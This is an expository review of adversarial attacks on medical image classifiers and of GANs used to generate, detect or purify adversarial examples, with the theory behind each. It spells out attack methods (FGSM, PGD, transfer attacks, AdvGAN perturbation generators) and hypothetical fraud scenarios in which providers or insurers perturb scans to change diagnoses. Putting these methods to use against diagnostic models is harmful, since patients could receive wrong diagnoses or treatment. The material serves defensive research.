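# Generative adversarial networks as defenses, and as sources of adversarial examples, in medical machine learning

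## Adversarial examples, GANs and why medical models are a target

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces data, such as images, and the discriminator classifies each item as real or generated. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* as a way of learning to imitate a collection of data.

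A model that reads retinal photographs, chest X-rays or pictures of moles can be accurate on ordinary images but give a wrong diagnosis when someone has deliberately made small changes to the image. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. They have used GANs to generate adversarial examples for training and testing, to detect them, and to reconstruct a clean version of the image before diagnosis. Attackers can also use GANs to generate adversarial examples.

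### Small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a deep network misclassify an image by adding a change barely noticeable to a person, which they found by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. Researchers had studied adversarial examples against simpler models earlier. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites work from 2004 on spam filters.

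For medical images, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the definition in symbols:

x' = x + δ, with f(x') ≠ y and d(x, x') ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ the change, f the model and y the correct label. The function d measures the size of the change, and ε, the perturbation budget, caps it. A common choice for d is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 lets an attacker change every pixel by at most one gray level in an 8-bit image. The budget is a stand-in for invisibility, which is harder to define mathematically. A small budget also leaves the clinical content unchanged, which distinguishes adversarial examples from scans tampered with to add or remove a tumor.

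To find a damaging δ, attackers turn the machinery of training around. Training relies on a loss function L, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label, and it lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights θ. An attacker holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change does harm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each entry and spending the whole budget in that direction:

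x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

They named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs a single gradient computation.

Changing each pixel by one gray level can be enough to fool a classifier because the small effects add up. For example, a linear classifier might take a gray image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 numbers). It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In this example, every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and a healthy patient's image scores −1, a probability of 0.27. The attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 1/255 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the score, but together they add 50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or about 1.97. This raises the score to 0.97 and the probability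 of disease to about 0.72.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because the damage comes from aligning the changes with the weights. If each pixel moved up or down one gray level with equal probability, most contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.009, smaller by a factor of 224 (the square root of the number of pixels). Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the score of a linear model can move by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so the possible shift grows with resolution even though no pixel changes more than before. When a linear classifier had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Pixel changes of that size are large and visible, though people can still read the digits.

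Goodfellow and colleagues thought the same arithmetic explained the failures of deep networks, because these networks behave too much like linear models. Many deep networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on roughly the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and reports that the path between the two images crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The worked example is therefore a proof for linear classifiers but only an analogy for the deep networks that hospitals would use, although FGSM still works on those networks.

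A stronger attack takes many small steps in place of one large one. In projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set it out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes an FGSM step of small size α, and applies the projection Π, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attacker then repeats the process with a gradient computed at the new point. Recomputing the gradient lets PGD follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM extrapolates in a straight line. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks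 would not do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Their evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas use the gradient, so an attacker needs the model's weights to compute them. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

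An attacker can still target a model without access to its internals. One method is to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques, according to NIST. Another is to train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it with PGD, and submit them to the real target. This relies on transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013: adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. If the target has a defense, the attacker may know about that too. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and NIST says every proposed defense should be tested against strong adaptive attacks.

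### How a GAN works

A GAN starts from random numbers. The generator G takes a list of them, the latent vector z, and turns it into an output G(z), say a chest X-ray of no actual patient. The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues stated the contest in one expression:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

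E is the average over real images x in the first term and over latent vectors in the second. The first term is high when the discriminator D assigns values near 1 to real images, and the second is high when D assigns values near 0 to generated images. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it.

Training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm draws a batch of real images and a batch of latent vectors, then adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to better separate real images from generated ones. Next, it draws new latent vectors and adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator's errors more likely. The generator never receives real images directly. According to Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), all its information about the training data comes through what the discriminator has learned.

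For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data/(p_data + p_g), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated images at a given point. Training the generator against this discriminator amounts to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. At the optimum, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The proof that training reaches this optimum assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best response at every step, but real training satisfies neither condition.

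Early in training, while the generated images are still poor, the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, the second term flattens out, and the generator gets almost no gradient to learn from. The 2014 paper's workaround was to train the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed the measure of difference itself. It considers two parallel vertical lines at a distance θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2 for every θ other than zero, so it does not change as the lines get closer. The Wasserstein or earth-mover distance, the least work needed to shift one distribution onto the other, is |θ|, so it shrinks as they approach.

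Their variant replaces the discriminator with a critic, which returns an unrestricted score in place of a probability:

min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

The critic's slope must not exceed 1 anywhere, or the critic could widen the gap between its scores for real and generated samples without limit. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this limit by clipping the critic's weights to a narrow range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) replaced clipping with a penalty that grows as the slope departs from 1. The team then trained 200 randomly chosen designs with both the standard objective and their own. At a middling threshold of image quality, 147 designs succeeded only with the penalty, none only with the standard objective, 42 with both and 11 with neither.

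The failure that matters most for medicine is mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the variety in its training data. In complete collapse, it maps many different latent vectors to the same output. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. Each image can still look normal on its own. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes a collapsed model as one that keeps producing a few high-scoring samples and does not reflect the diversity of the data.

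Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training a critic all the way to its optimum makes collapse impossible. But when Gulrajani and colleagues compared methods on pictures of bedrooms, every method except their own was unstable or collapsed for at least some network designs. The methods that failed included the clipped Wasserstein version. Medical collections are hard for any of these methods because, as Dong and colleagues point out, they tend to be small and unbalanced, with few examples of rare conditions. A generator that has learned ordinary chests well and unusual ones hardly at all would still produce convincing pictures. A defense that treats those pictures as the standard for a normal image would also handle unusual chests poorly.

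### GAN training and adversarial training

The word "adversarial" has led to a good deal of confusion, since adversarial training is a separate technique and needs no GAN. It means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

min over θ: E[ max over δ within the budget: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training is also a min-max problem, but its inner search uses an attack such as PGD to find changes to the pixels of one image, whereas a GAN's inner search runs over the weights of a second network, the discriminator. Adversarial training produces a diagnostic model that resists some attacks, while GAN training produces a generator, which by itself can neither diagnose nor defend against attacks. A developer can combine the two methods by using a GAN's generator to supply the adversarial examples for adversarial training.

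In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the classifier's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size, as a control, left the error between 86% and 91%. Mądry and colleagues trained models against PGD that kept 89% accuracy on digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. In 2025, NIST still counted adversarial training among the most promising defenses, but noted that it lowers accuracy. In a diagnostic model, lower accuracy means more wrong diagnoses, even for patients whose data nobody has attacked.

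### The 2018 case for medicine as a target

Most of this early work used digits and everyday photographs. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues brought the problem to medicine in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). The US Food and Drug Administration had just cleared, in April 2018, the first image-reading algorithm that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. They built three classifiers from public data, each modeled on a well-known published system: one for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina) in photographs of the back of the eye, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up images of the skin. All three started from a pretrained ResNet-50 network.

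The team attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.02, and separately with adversarial patches, which are visible fragments that an attacker computes once and can then paste onto any image. For comparison, the team also pasted patches cut from ordinary images that the model had rated most strongly as the target class. The table shows the share of test images that each model classified correctly.

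| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

The white-box PGD attack reversed every diagnosis, reducing the models' accuracy to zero, far below what guessing between two possible answers would score. Their average confidence in the wrong diagnoses was 100%. The controls rule out the possibility that anything stuck onto an image would have had the same effect.

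Finlayson and colleagues produced the black-box rows by training an independent copy with the same architecture as the target and transferring attacks from it. NIST now classes an attacker who knows the architecture as gray-box, so these figures are weak evidence of how well an attacker with no knowledge of the model would do. Their partial answer was that nearly all successful medical image models of the time were fine-tuned versions of a few standard networks, which makes the architecture easy to guess. None of the three models had any defense.

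Finlayson and colleagues also argued that there were financial incentives to attack medical models. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already choose billing codes to get the highest payment, and insurers spend millions on catching them. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to begin requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying, which would give providers a financial reason to alter images. They cited a Florida dermatologist who had received a 22-year sentence after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If a model checked the images, such a doctor could add a perturbation to those of borderline cases to get the procedures approved. A drug company might do the same to scans that measure tumors in a trial. An insurer could also alter mildly positive retinal images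 to avoid paying for eye surgery.

They added several technical reasons why medicine might be an easier target than, say, self-driving cars. Specialists often disagree about the correct reading of an image, so reviewers can't easily expose an attack on a borderline case. Scanners and cameras take pictures under standard conditions, so the attacker doesn't have to allow for changes in light and angle. Hospital software also changes slowly. In 2013 most US hospitals still coded diseases with a system from 1978, although its successor had appeared in 1990. Checking that an image belongs to the patient stops a fraudster from swapping in somebody else's scan, but not from adding a faint perturbation to the patient's own.

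The experimental attacks are convincing, but the account of why anyone would use them is a forecast, and Finlayson and colleagues presented their cases as hypothetical. The forecast depends on insurers and regulators handing decisions to algorithms, and on fraudsters choosing gradient computations over simpler tricks. Evidence from outside medicine gives some reason to doubt that fraudsters would do so. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases from a commercial phishing-page detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization.

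### Three defensive uses of a GAN

The first use is to produce adversarial examples. Instead of running PGD on each image, developers train a generator that takes an image and returns a perturbation or an altered image in one pass. They can add the results to the training set or reserve them for testing the finished model. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a review of 289 publications on GANs in computer security, sets a useful standard for claims of this kind. A study should state the attacker, the attacker's knowledge and budget, and the effect on unaltered data, and preferably include an adaptive attack or one not used in training.

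Detection relies mainly on the discriminator, which is already trained to distinguish two kinds of input. Developers can train it to separate clean images from attacked ones, or train a GAN only on clean images and flag any image it reconstructs badly. The diagnostic model is unchanged, and a person reviews the flagged images. Detection looked promising in medicine after researchers found that common attacks on medical images were easy to detect.

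The third use, purification, tries to repair the image. *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes it as projecting an input back onto the set of clean data, usually by removing noise or by reconstruction. With a GAN, the defender searches for the latent vector whose output is closest to the incoming image and passes that output to the diagnostic model. The diagnostic model needs no retraining, but it receives the generator's closest match instead of the patient's actual image. Recent work on purification has mostly moved to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. With either kind of model, the reconstruction has to preserve the finding as well as the anatomy, and Dong and colleagues warn that the decisive region of a medical image often occupies only a few pixels.

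## What theory says a GAN can and cannot protect against

The argument for purification is geometric. A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 50,176 dimensions, one for each pixel. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Real X-rays vary in far fewer ways, such as the patient's build and posture or the exposure, so researchers suppose that they lie on or near a thin curved surface called a manifold. An attacker who changes pixels without regard to anatomy will usually push the image off that surface. The set of images a generator can produce is called its range, and for a generator with a latent vector of 100 numbers, the range has at most 100 dimensions. If training has brought the range close to the real images, replacing an input with the nearest point in the range should undo much of the attack.

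*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces each image with the nearest one the generator can produce. This projection is meant to leave clean images almost unchanged while reducing adversarial changes. The paper supports the first effect with a proof that the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero if the networks have enough capacity and training converges to the real distribution. It offers the second effect as a hypothesis.

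### Projection in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows where the hypothesis can fail. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, h and v, and the generator's range is the horizontal line v = 0. Projection keeps h and sets v to zero. The diagnostic model computes the score h + 10v and reports disease when the score exceeds 3.5. A healthy patient's image lies on the line at (3, 0) and scores 3.

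| Input | Score before projection | After projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at right angles to the line: (3, 0.1) | 4.0, disease | (3, 0) | 3.0, healthy |
| Attack along the line: (3.6, 0) | 3.6, disease | (3.6, 0) | 3.6, disease |
| Real lesion the generator never learned: (3, 1) | 13.0, disease | (3, 0) | 3.0, healthy |

Projection completely removes the first attack but has no effect on the second. It still makes the attacker's job harder, because a change along the line must exceed 0.5 to succeed, while 0.05 was enough at right angles to it. However, projection also deletes the lesion, because it uses only the coordinates, and a vertical shift has the same form whether a tumor or an attacker caused it.

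The weight on v could be 10 or any other number without changing the model's output on the training data, because v is always zero on the line. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a version of this for two-layer networks trained on data in a flat subspace. Gradient training changes the first layer's weights only in directions that occur in the data. In all other directions the weights keep their random starting values, so a small change perpendicular to the subspace can flip the output. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large ones, make the network less vulnerable to such changes. Medical images almost certainly lie on a curved surface, if they lie on one at all, and the paper leaves that case open.

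Projection has a much stronger guarantee against random noise. Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks* that a gradient search for the nearest generated image leaves a share of the noise energy (its squared size) proportional to k/n, where k is the length of the latent vector and n is the number of pixels. With 100 latent numbers and 50,176 pixels, k/n is about 0.2%. The proof assumes that the clean image lies in the generator's range, the generator's weights are random, and each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before. *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (2022) relaxes the condition on widths. A trained medical generator does not have random weights, but Heckel and colleagues saw the same rate in experiments with trained generators.

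The assumption of random noise fails because an attacker chooses the change and can direct all of it along the generator's range, where projection removes none of it. The assumption that the clean image lies in that range is also doubtful in medicine. Heckel and colleagues point out that projection removes part of the signal when the image lies outside the range, and Nandy (2020), in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, calls it an open problem whether a generator can capture the complete surface of clean data for complex inputs.

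### Do attacks leave the surface?

Researchers can measure the direction in which attacks leave the surface of legitimate images when they know that surface. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images by shifting, rotating and stretching letters from 1,000 typefaces, so every legitimate image came from a known formula. When they projected ordinary adversarial examples back onto the surface, they almost always recovered the original image. This showed that the attacks had left the surface nearly at right angles, as the argument for purification assumes.

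Stutz and colleagues then restricted the attack to the surface. Successful examples were much harder to find, and they looked like meaningful edits. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8. Stutz and colleagues classify these as ordinary generalization errors because the model misclassifies an image that could have occurred naturally. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) found that single attacks combined changes off the surface with changes along it. In one example, the large change off the surface was hard to interpret, while the small change along it began to turn an 8 into a 2 by opening its loops.

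Other evidence is less favorable to purification. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks along an approximate surface succeeded more often than attacks off it, though some of these examples may have lain slightly off the true surface because it was only estimated. But an attacker who knows the generator doesn't need the true surface, only a latent vector whose output the diagnostic model misclassifies. For this reason, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes a classifier as no less vulnerable with a projection in front of it.

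A purifier can also search for a probable image instead of the nearest generated one. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, search a small neighborhood of the input for an image that a denoising model reconstructs well. They proved that the search recovers a local peak of the model's learned density as the noise level approaches zero. The proof requires local assumptions about the model, and the method requires a suitable peak within the search radius. They seek peaks because classifiers tend to be more accurate on common kinds of image. For an image of a rare disease, however, the nearest peak may be an image of a healthy patient. The search radius limits how much the image can change, which would protect a large lesion better than a faint one.

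### What the ideal discriminator computes

Detection leaves the image alone and so avoids these reconstruction errors. Its theory starts from the formula for the best possible discriminator, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived in the original GAN paper. For a fixed generator, each image x contributes this amount to the quantity that the discriminator maximizes:

p_real(x) · log D(x) + p_generated(x) · log(1 − D(x))

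A discriminator of unlimited capacity can choose its output separately for every image, so each contribution can be maximized alone. The derivative with respect to D(x) is zero when p_real(x)/D(x) = p_generated(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. If an image is three times as likely under the real distribution as under the generated one, D* is 3/4. A perfect generator makes the two densities equal, so D* is 1/2 everywhere and cannot distinguish real images from generated ones.

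Many attacked images would occur in neither distribution, and for these the formula becomes 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. An actual network still outputs a number for such an image, but the training objective does not determine that number.

In practice, generators fall well short of the optimum. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network with only four convolutional layers could tell real images from generated ones with nearly 100% accuracy, for every generative model tested. So a discriminator can learn a lot about a generator's flaws, but an attacker's changes need not resemble them.

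Developers can instead train the discriminator on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The derivation is the same, with p_attacked in place of p_generated, and shows why the result may not carry over to new attacks. Suppose the attacked training images all come from FGSM, and a different attack produces an image where the clean density is 0.001 and the FGSM density is 0.000001. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.001/0.001001, or about 0.999, and classifies the image as clean. This output is correct for the training task, because a clean image is far more likely than an FGSM example at that point.

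*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar weakness in adversarial training, which tends to overfit to known attacks. By its account, purifiers trained on clean images cope better with unseen attacks but are less robust to known ones, and they too lower accuracy on clean images.

A developer might avoid the problem by training a detector only on clean images and having it reject anything unfamiliar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no guarantee for such detection can hold for all distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection becomes learnable if a gap of at least some known distance τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but that requiring only that they never overlap is not enough. If there is such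 a gap and the familiar inputs also occupy a bounded region, a fixed number of training examples suffices for any required accuracy.

Medical images meet the second condition because pixel values have limits. The difficulty is the gap τ, which must be smaller than ε because an adversarial example lies within ε of a clean image. Without other assumptions, the learning rule that Garov and Chaudhuri analyze accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training image. Two X-rays of the same patient taken a minute apart will differ by more than one gray level somewhere, so with ε = 1/255 the rule would reject nearly every new patient's image until the training set became impossibly large. Practical detectors rely on further regularities in the data, and an attacker can search for inputs that share them.

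### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting an attack is equivalent to diagnosing correctly in spite of it, apart from the computation required and a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Many researchers have assumed that detection must be easier.

In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From such a detector Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

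1. Run the detector on the incoming image x'. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x', search all images within ε/2 of x' for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to make x'. If the detector accepts x', its label is correct, because x' is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x', the search must find an accepted image within ε/2 of x', since x is one such image. Any image the search finds is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so the detector labels that image correctly too.

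A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore yield a classifier with at least 90% at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers of the time reached about 79% at 4/255 without extra data. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. If the results for 12 of them were correct, they would yield classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector would yield a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a perturbation size where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

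Step 2 is computationally intractable when the detector is a deep network, because it requires searching every image within ε/2, so nobody can run the resulting classifier on real images. The theorem therefore does not rule out that practical detection is easier than practical classification. Tramèr is still suspicious of strong detection claims, because the construction needs no additional training data and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. This judgment applies to current methods, and a way to convert computing time into robustness would undermine it.

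The theorem makes no assumption about the images, so it applies to X-rays as well as photographs. It requires a measure of change that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels covered, does not obey it, so the theorem does not cover patches like those that Finlayson and colleagues pasted onto medical images. The theorem also applies only to detectors meant to withstand every attack within the budget. A hospital could still benefit from a detector that catches a few common attacks and sends the images it rejects to a radiologist.

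### How many patients robust learning needs

The evidence about data goes back to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which studied an artificial problem with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. Each image has d pixels and equals y · θ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The vector θ is the average image of the positive class and has length √d, so a typical entry has magnitude about 1. The standard deviation σ can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d.

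One labeled image is then enough, with high probability, to train a classifier that is wrong at most 1% of the time. For a perturbation of fixed size ε, the number of images needed for robust learning grows roughly as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many images suffice for a simple averaging classifier. They also proved a lower bound for the case where the noise is at its largest level and θ is random. In that case, any learning algorithm with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d images has an expected robust error close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

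The reason is that small effects add up across many pixels, which is also why FGSM works. Suppose images have 50,176 pixels, the entries of θ are +1 or −1, and σ = 9. If a classifier uses a single positive training image as its weights, a new positive image scores about 50,000 on average, with a spread of about 18,000, so negative scores are rare. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average magnitude is about 7.2. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.25, far less than the noise, can lower the score by 0.25 × 50,176 × 7.2, or about 90,000, which is enough to reverse the diagnosis. Averaging 81 labeled images, with the signs of the negative ones reversed, cuts the noise in the weights from 9 to 1. Their average magnitude falls to about 1.2, so the attacker can lower the score by only about 15,000, which is too little to change a typical diagnosis.

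Medical images do not fit this model closely. Neighboring pixels in a scan are correlated, and disease takes many forms, so a hospital cannot use √d to calculate how many patients it needs. The size of the gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every pixel is either −1 or +1, linear classifiers again need many more images for robustness, but rounding each pixel to the nearer value before classifying removes the need for extra images. Rounding helps with handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. X-rays and skin photographs carry information in intermediate shades, so rounding would destroy some of the detail doctors look for.

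Experiments on photographs agree with the general prediction. An adversarially trained network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly even under attack, but on new images Schmidt and colleagues measured only 47% accuracy under attack, compared with about 87% without it. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for similar artificial models that additional data can at first widen the gap between robust and standard models in accuracy on unaltered images.

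Some of the additional data could be unlabeled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into ordinary error and instability, meaning how often a perturbation changes the prediction. Measuring instability doesn't require a diagnosis, so a hospital could use unlabeled scans, as long as they came from additional patients.

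### Whether generated images count as new patients

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to any procedure that takes n images and returns a classifier, including one that trains a GAN on those images, generates a million more and trains the classifier on all of them. In their Gaussian model, a GAN trained only on the same patients therefore cannot reduce the number of patients required.

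Generated images can nevertheless improve adversarial training in practice. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a generative model on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, labeled its output with an ordinary classifier, and ran adversarial training on the original and generated images together. Robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 reached 66.10%, up from a previous best of 57.14% without outside data. Even blurry images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class added 0.93 percentage points.

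This is consistent with the lower bound, which limits the best possible algorithm. Ordinary adversarial training falls short of that limit and overfits badly. The generated images probably help by giving it more varied examples to train on. The largest gain came from a diffusion model, whose samples covered the real distribution more closely than those of the two GANs tested. Sehwag and colleagues also found diffusion models more useful than GANs for this purpose.

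Sehwag and colleagues proved a limit on how much a classifier's average robustness can differ between generated and real data. They define average robustness as the mean distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. The difference is at most the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, computed within each class and then averaged. The theorem holds for any classifier but assumes that each diagnosis makes up the same share of both datasets. A developer can meet this assumption by choosing how many images of each class to generate, provided the labels are correct.

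Small medical datasets make it hard to keep the average distance between real and generated images small, and even a small average can obscure the patients most at risk. If an unusual form of a disease makes up 1% of cases and the generator never produces it, the distance from those images to the generated ones has a weight of only 1% in the average for that disease. The bound can therefore remain small while the classifier has no robustness for these patients.

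Gowal and colleagues give conditions under which training on generated images would match training on the real distribution. The classifier that supplies the labels must be correct on every realistic image, and the generated distribution must equal the real one. If model capacity and computing power are unlimited, the two distributions need not be equal, but the generator must still be able to produce every kind of realistic image and must not produce images that fool the labeling classifier. A medical GAN with partial mode collapse fails even this weaker condition, and a classifier that mislabels a rare tumor will also mislabel every generated copy of it. A generator trained on other hospitals' patients could do better, because its images would contain information that the local training set lacks.

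## Experiments with generators that produce adversarial examples

Developers can also use a generator to produce adversarial examples for training, rather than extra ordinary images. Once trained, the generator needs only one forward pass per image, whereas PGD computes a gradient at every step. Most tests of this idea have used handwritten digits and small photographs, but a few have used medical images.

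### Training a network to perturb images

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, on which much of the later work builds. Its generator G takes an image x in place of a latent vector and outputs a perturbation G(x) of the same dimensions. Two other networks receive the altered image x + G(x): a discriminator D, which judges whether the image is an original, and the target classifier f, whose weights stay fixed. The training objective combines three losses:

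L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

Minimizing the loss L_adv = E[ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t)] trains the generator G to make the classifier f assign a wrong label t chosen by the attacker. The classification loss ℓ is small when f assigns that label. An attacker who would accept any wrong label instead trains the generator to raise the classification loss on the correct label.

The loss term L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] trains the generator to make the altered images, x + G(x), look realistic. It is the usual GAN objective, with altered images in place of images generated from random numbers.

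The loss L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)] discourages large perturbations. The ℓ2 norm ‖G(x)‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and c is a limit that the developer sets. If c is 2, a perturbation of length 1.5 adds nothing to the total loss, while one of length 2.5 adds 0.5β, where β is the weight of L_hinge. The larger perturbation can still lower the total loss if it reduces the other terms by more than 0.5β. A developer who needs a strict limit therefore has to cap the generator's output as well.

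The discriminator made the attack more effective as well as more realistic. On handwritten digits, with no pixel changing by more than 0.3, the full objective had a success rate of 98.3%. The rate fell to 91.1% without the discriminator, and to 86.2% when Xiao and colleagues also replaced the hinge with a plain penalty on the perturbation's length. In a separate test on photographs, with pixel changes limited to 0.01, they showed 50 online workers pairs of original and altered images for two seconds each. The workers chose the altered image as more realistic 49.4% of the time, which is close to chance. A radiologist looks at an image for longer and knows what normal anatomy looks like, so this result may not hold for X-rays.

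### What a trained generator offers a defender

The clearest advantage of a generator is its speed. A trained AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, while FGSM took 0.06 seconds and an attack that optimized each perturbation separately took more than three hours. AdvGAN's time excludes training the generator, which a defender must repeat or continue whenever the classifier changes.

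Variety is a less certain advantage of generators. AdvGAN's generator has no random input, so it always outputs the same perturbation for a given image and target, whereas PGD can start from a new random point each time. A developer can add a latent vector to the generator's input, but none of the three losses rewards the generator for using it. The examples may also work only against the classifier the generator was trained to fool. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), which proposes a successor, reports that AdvGAN has difficulty producing examples that both closely resemble the original image and transfer to other models.

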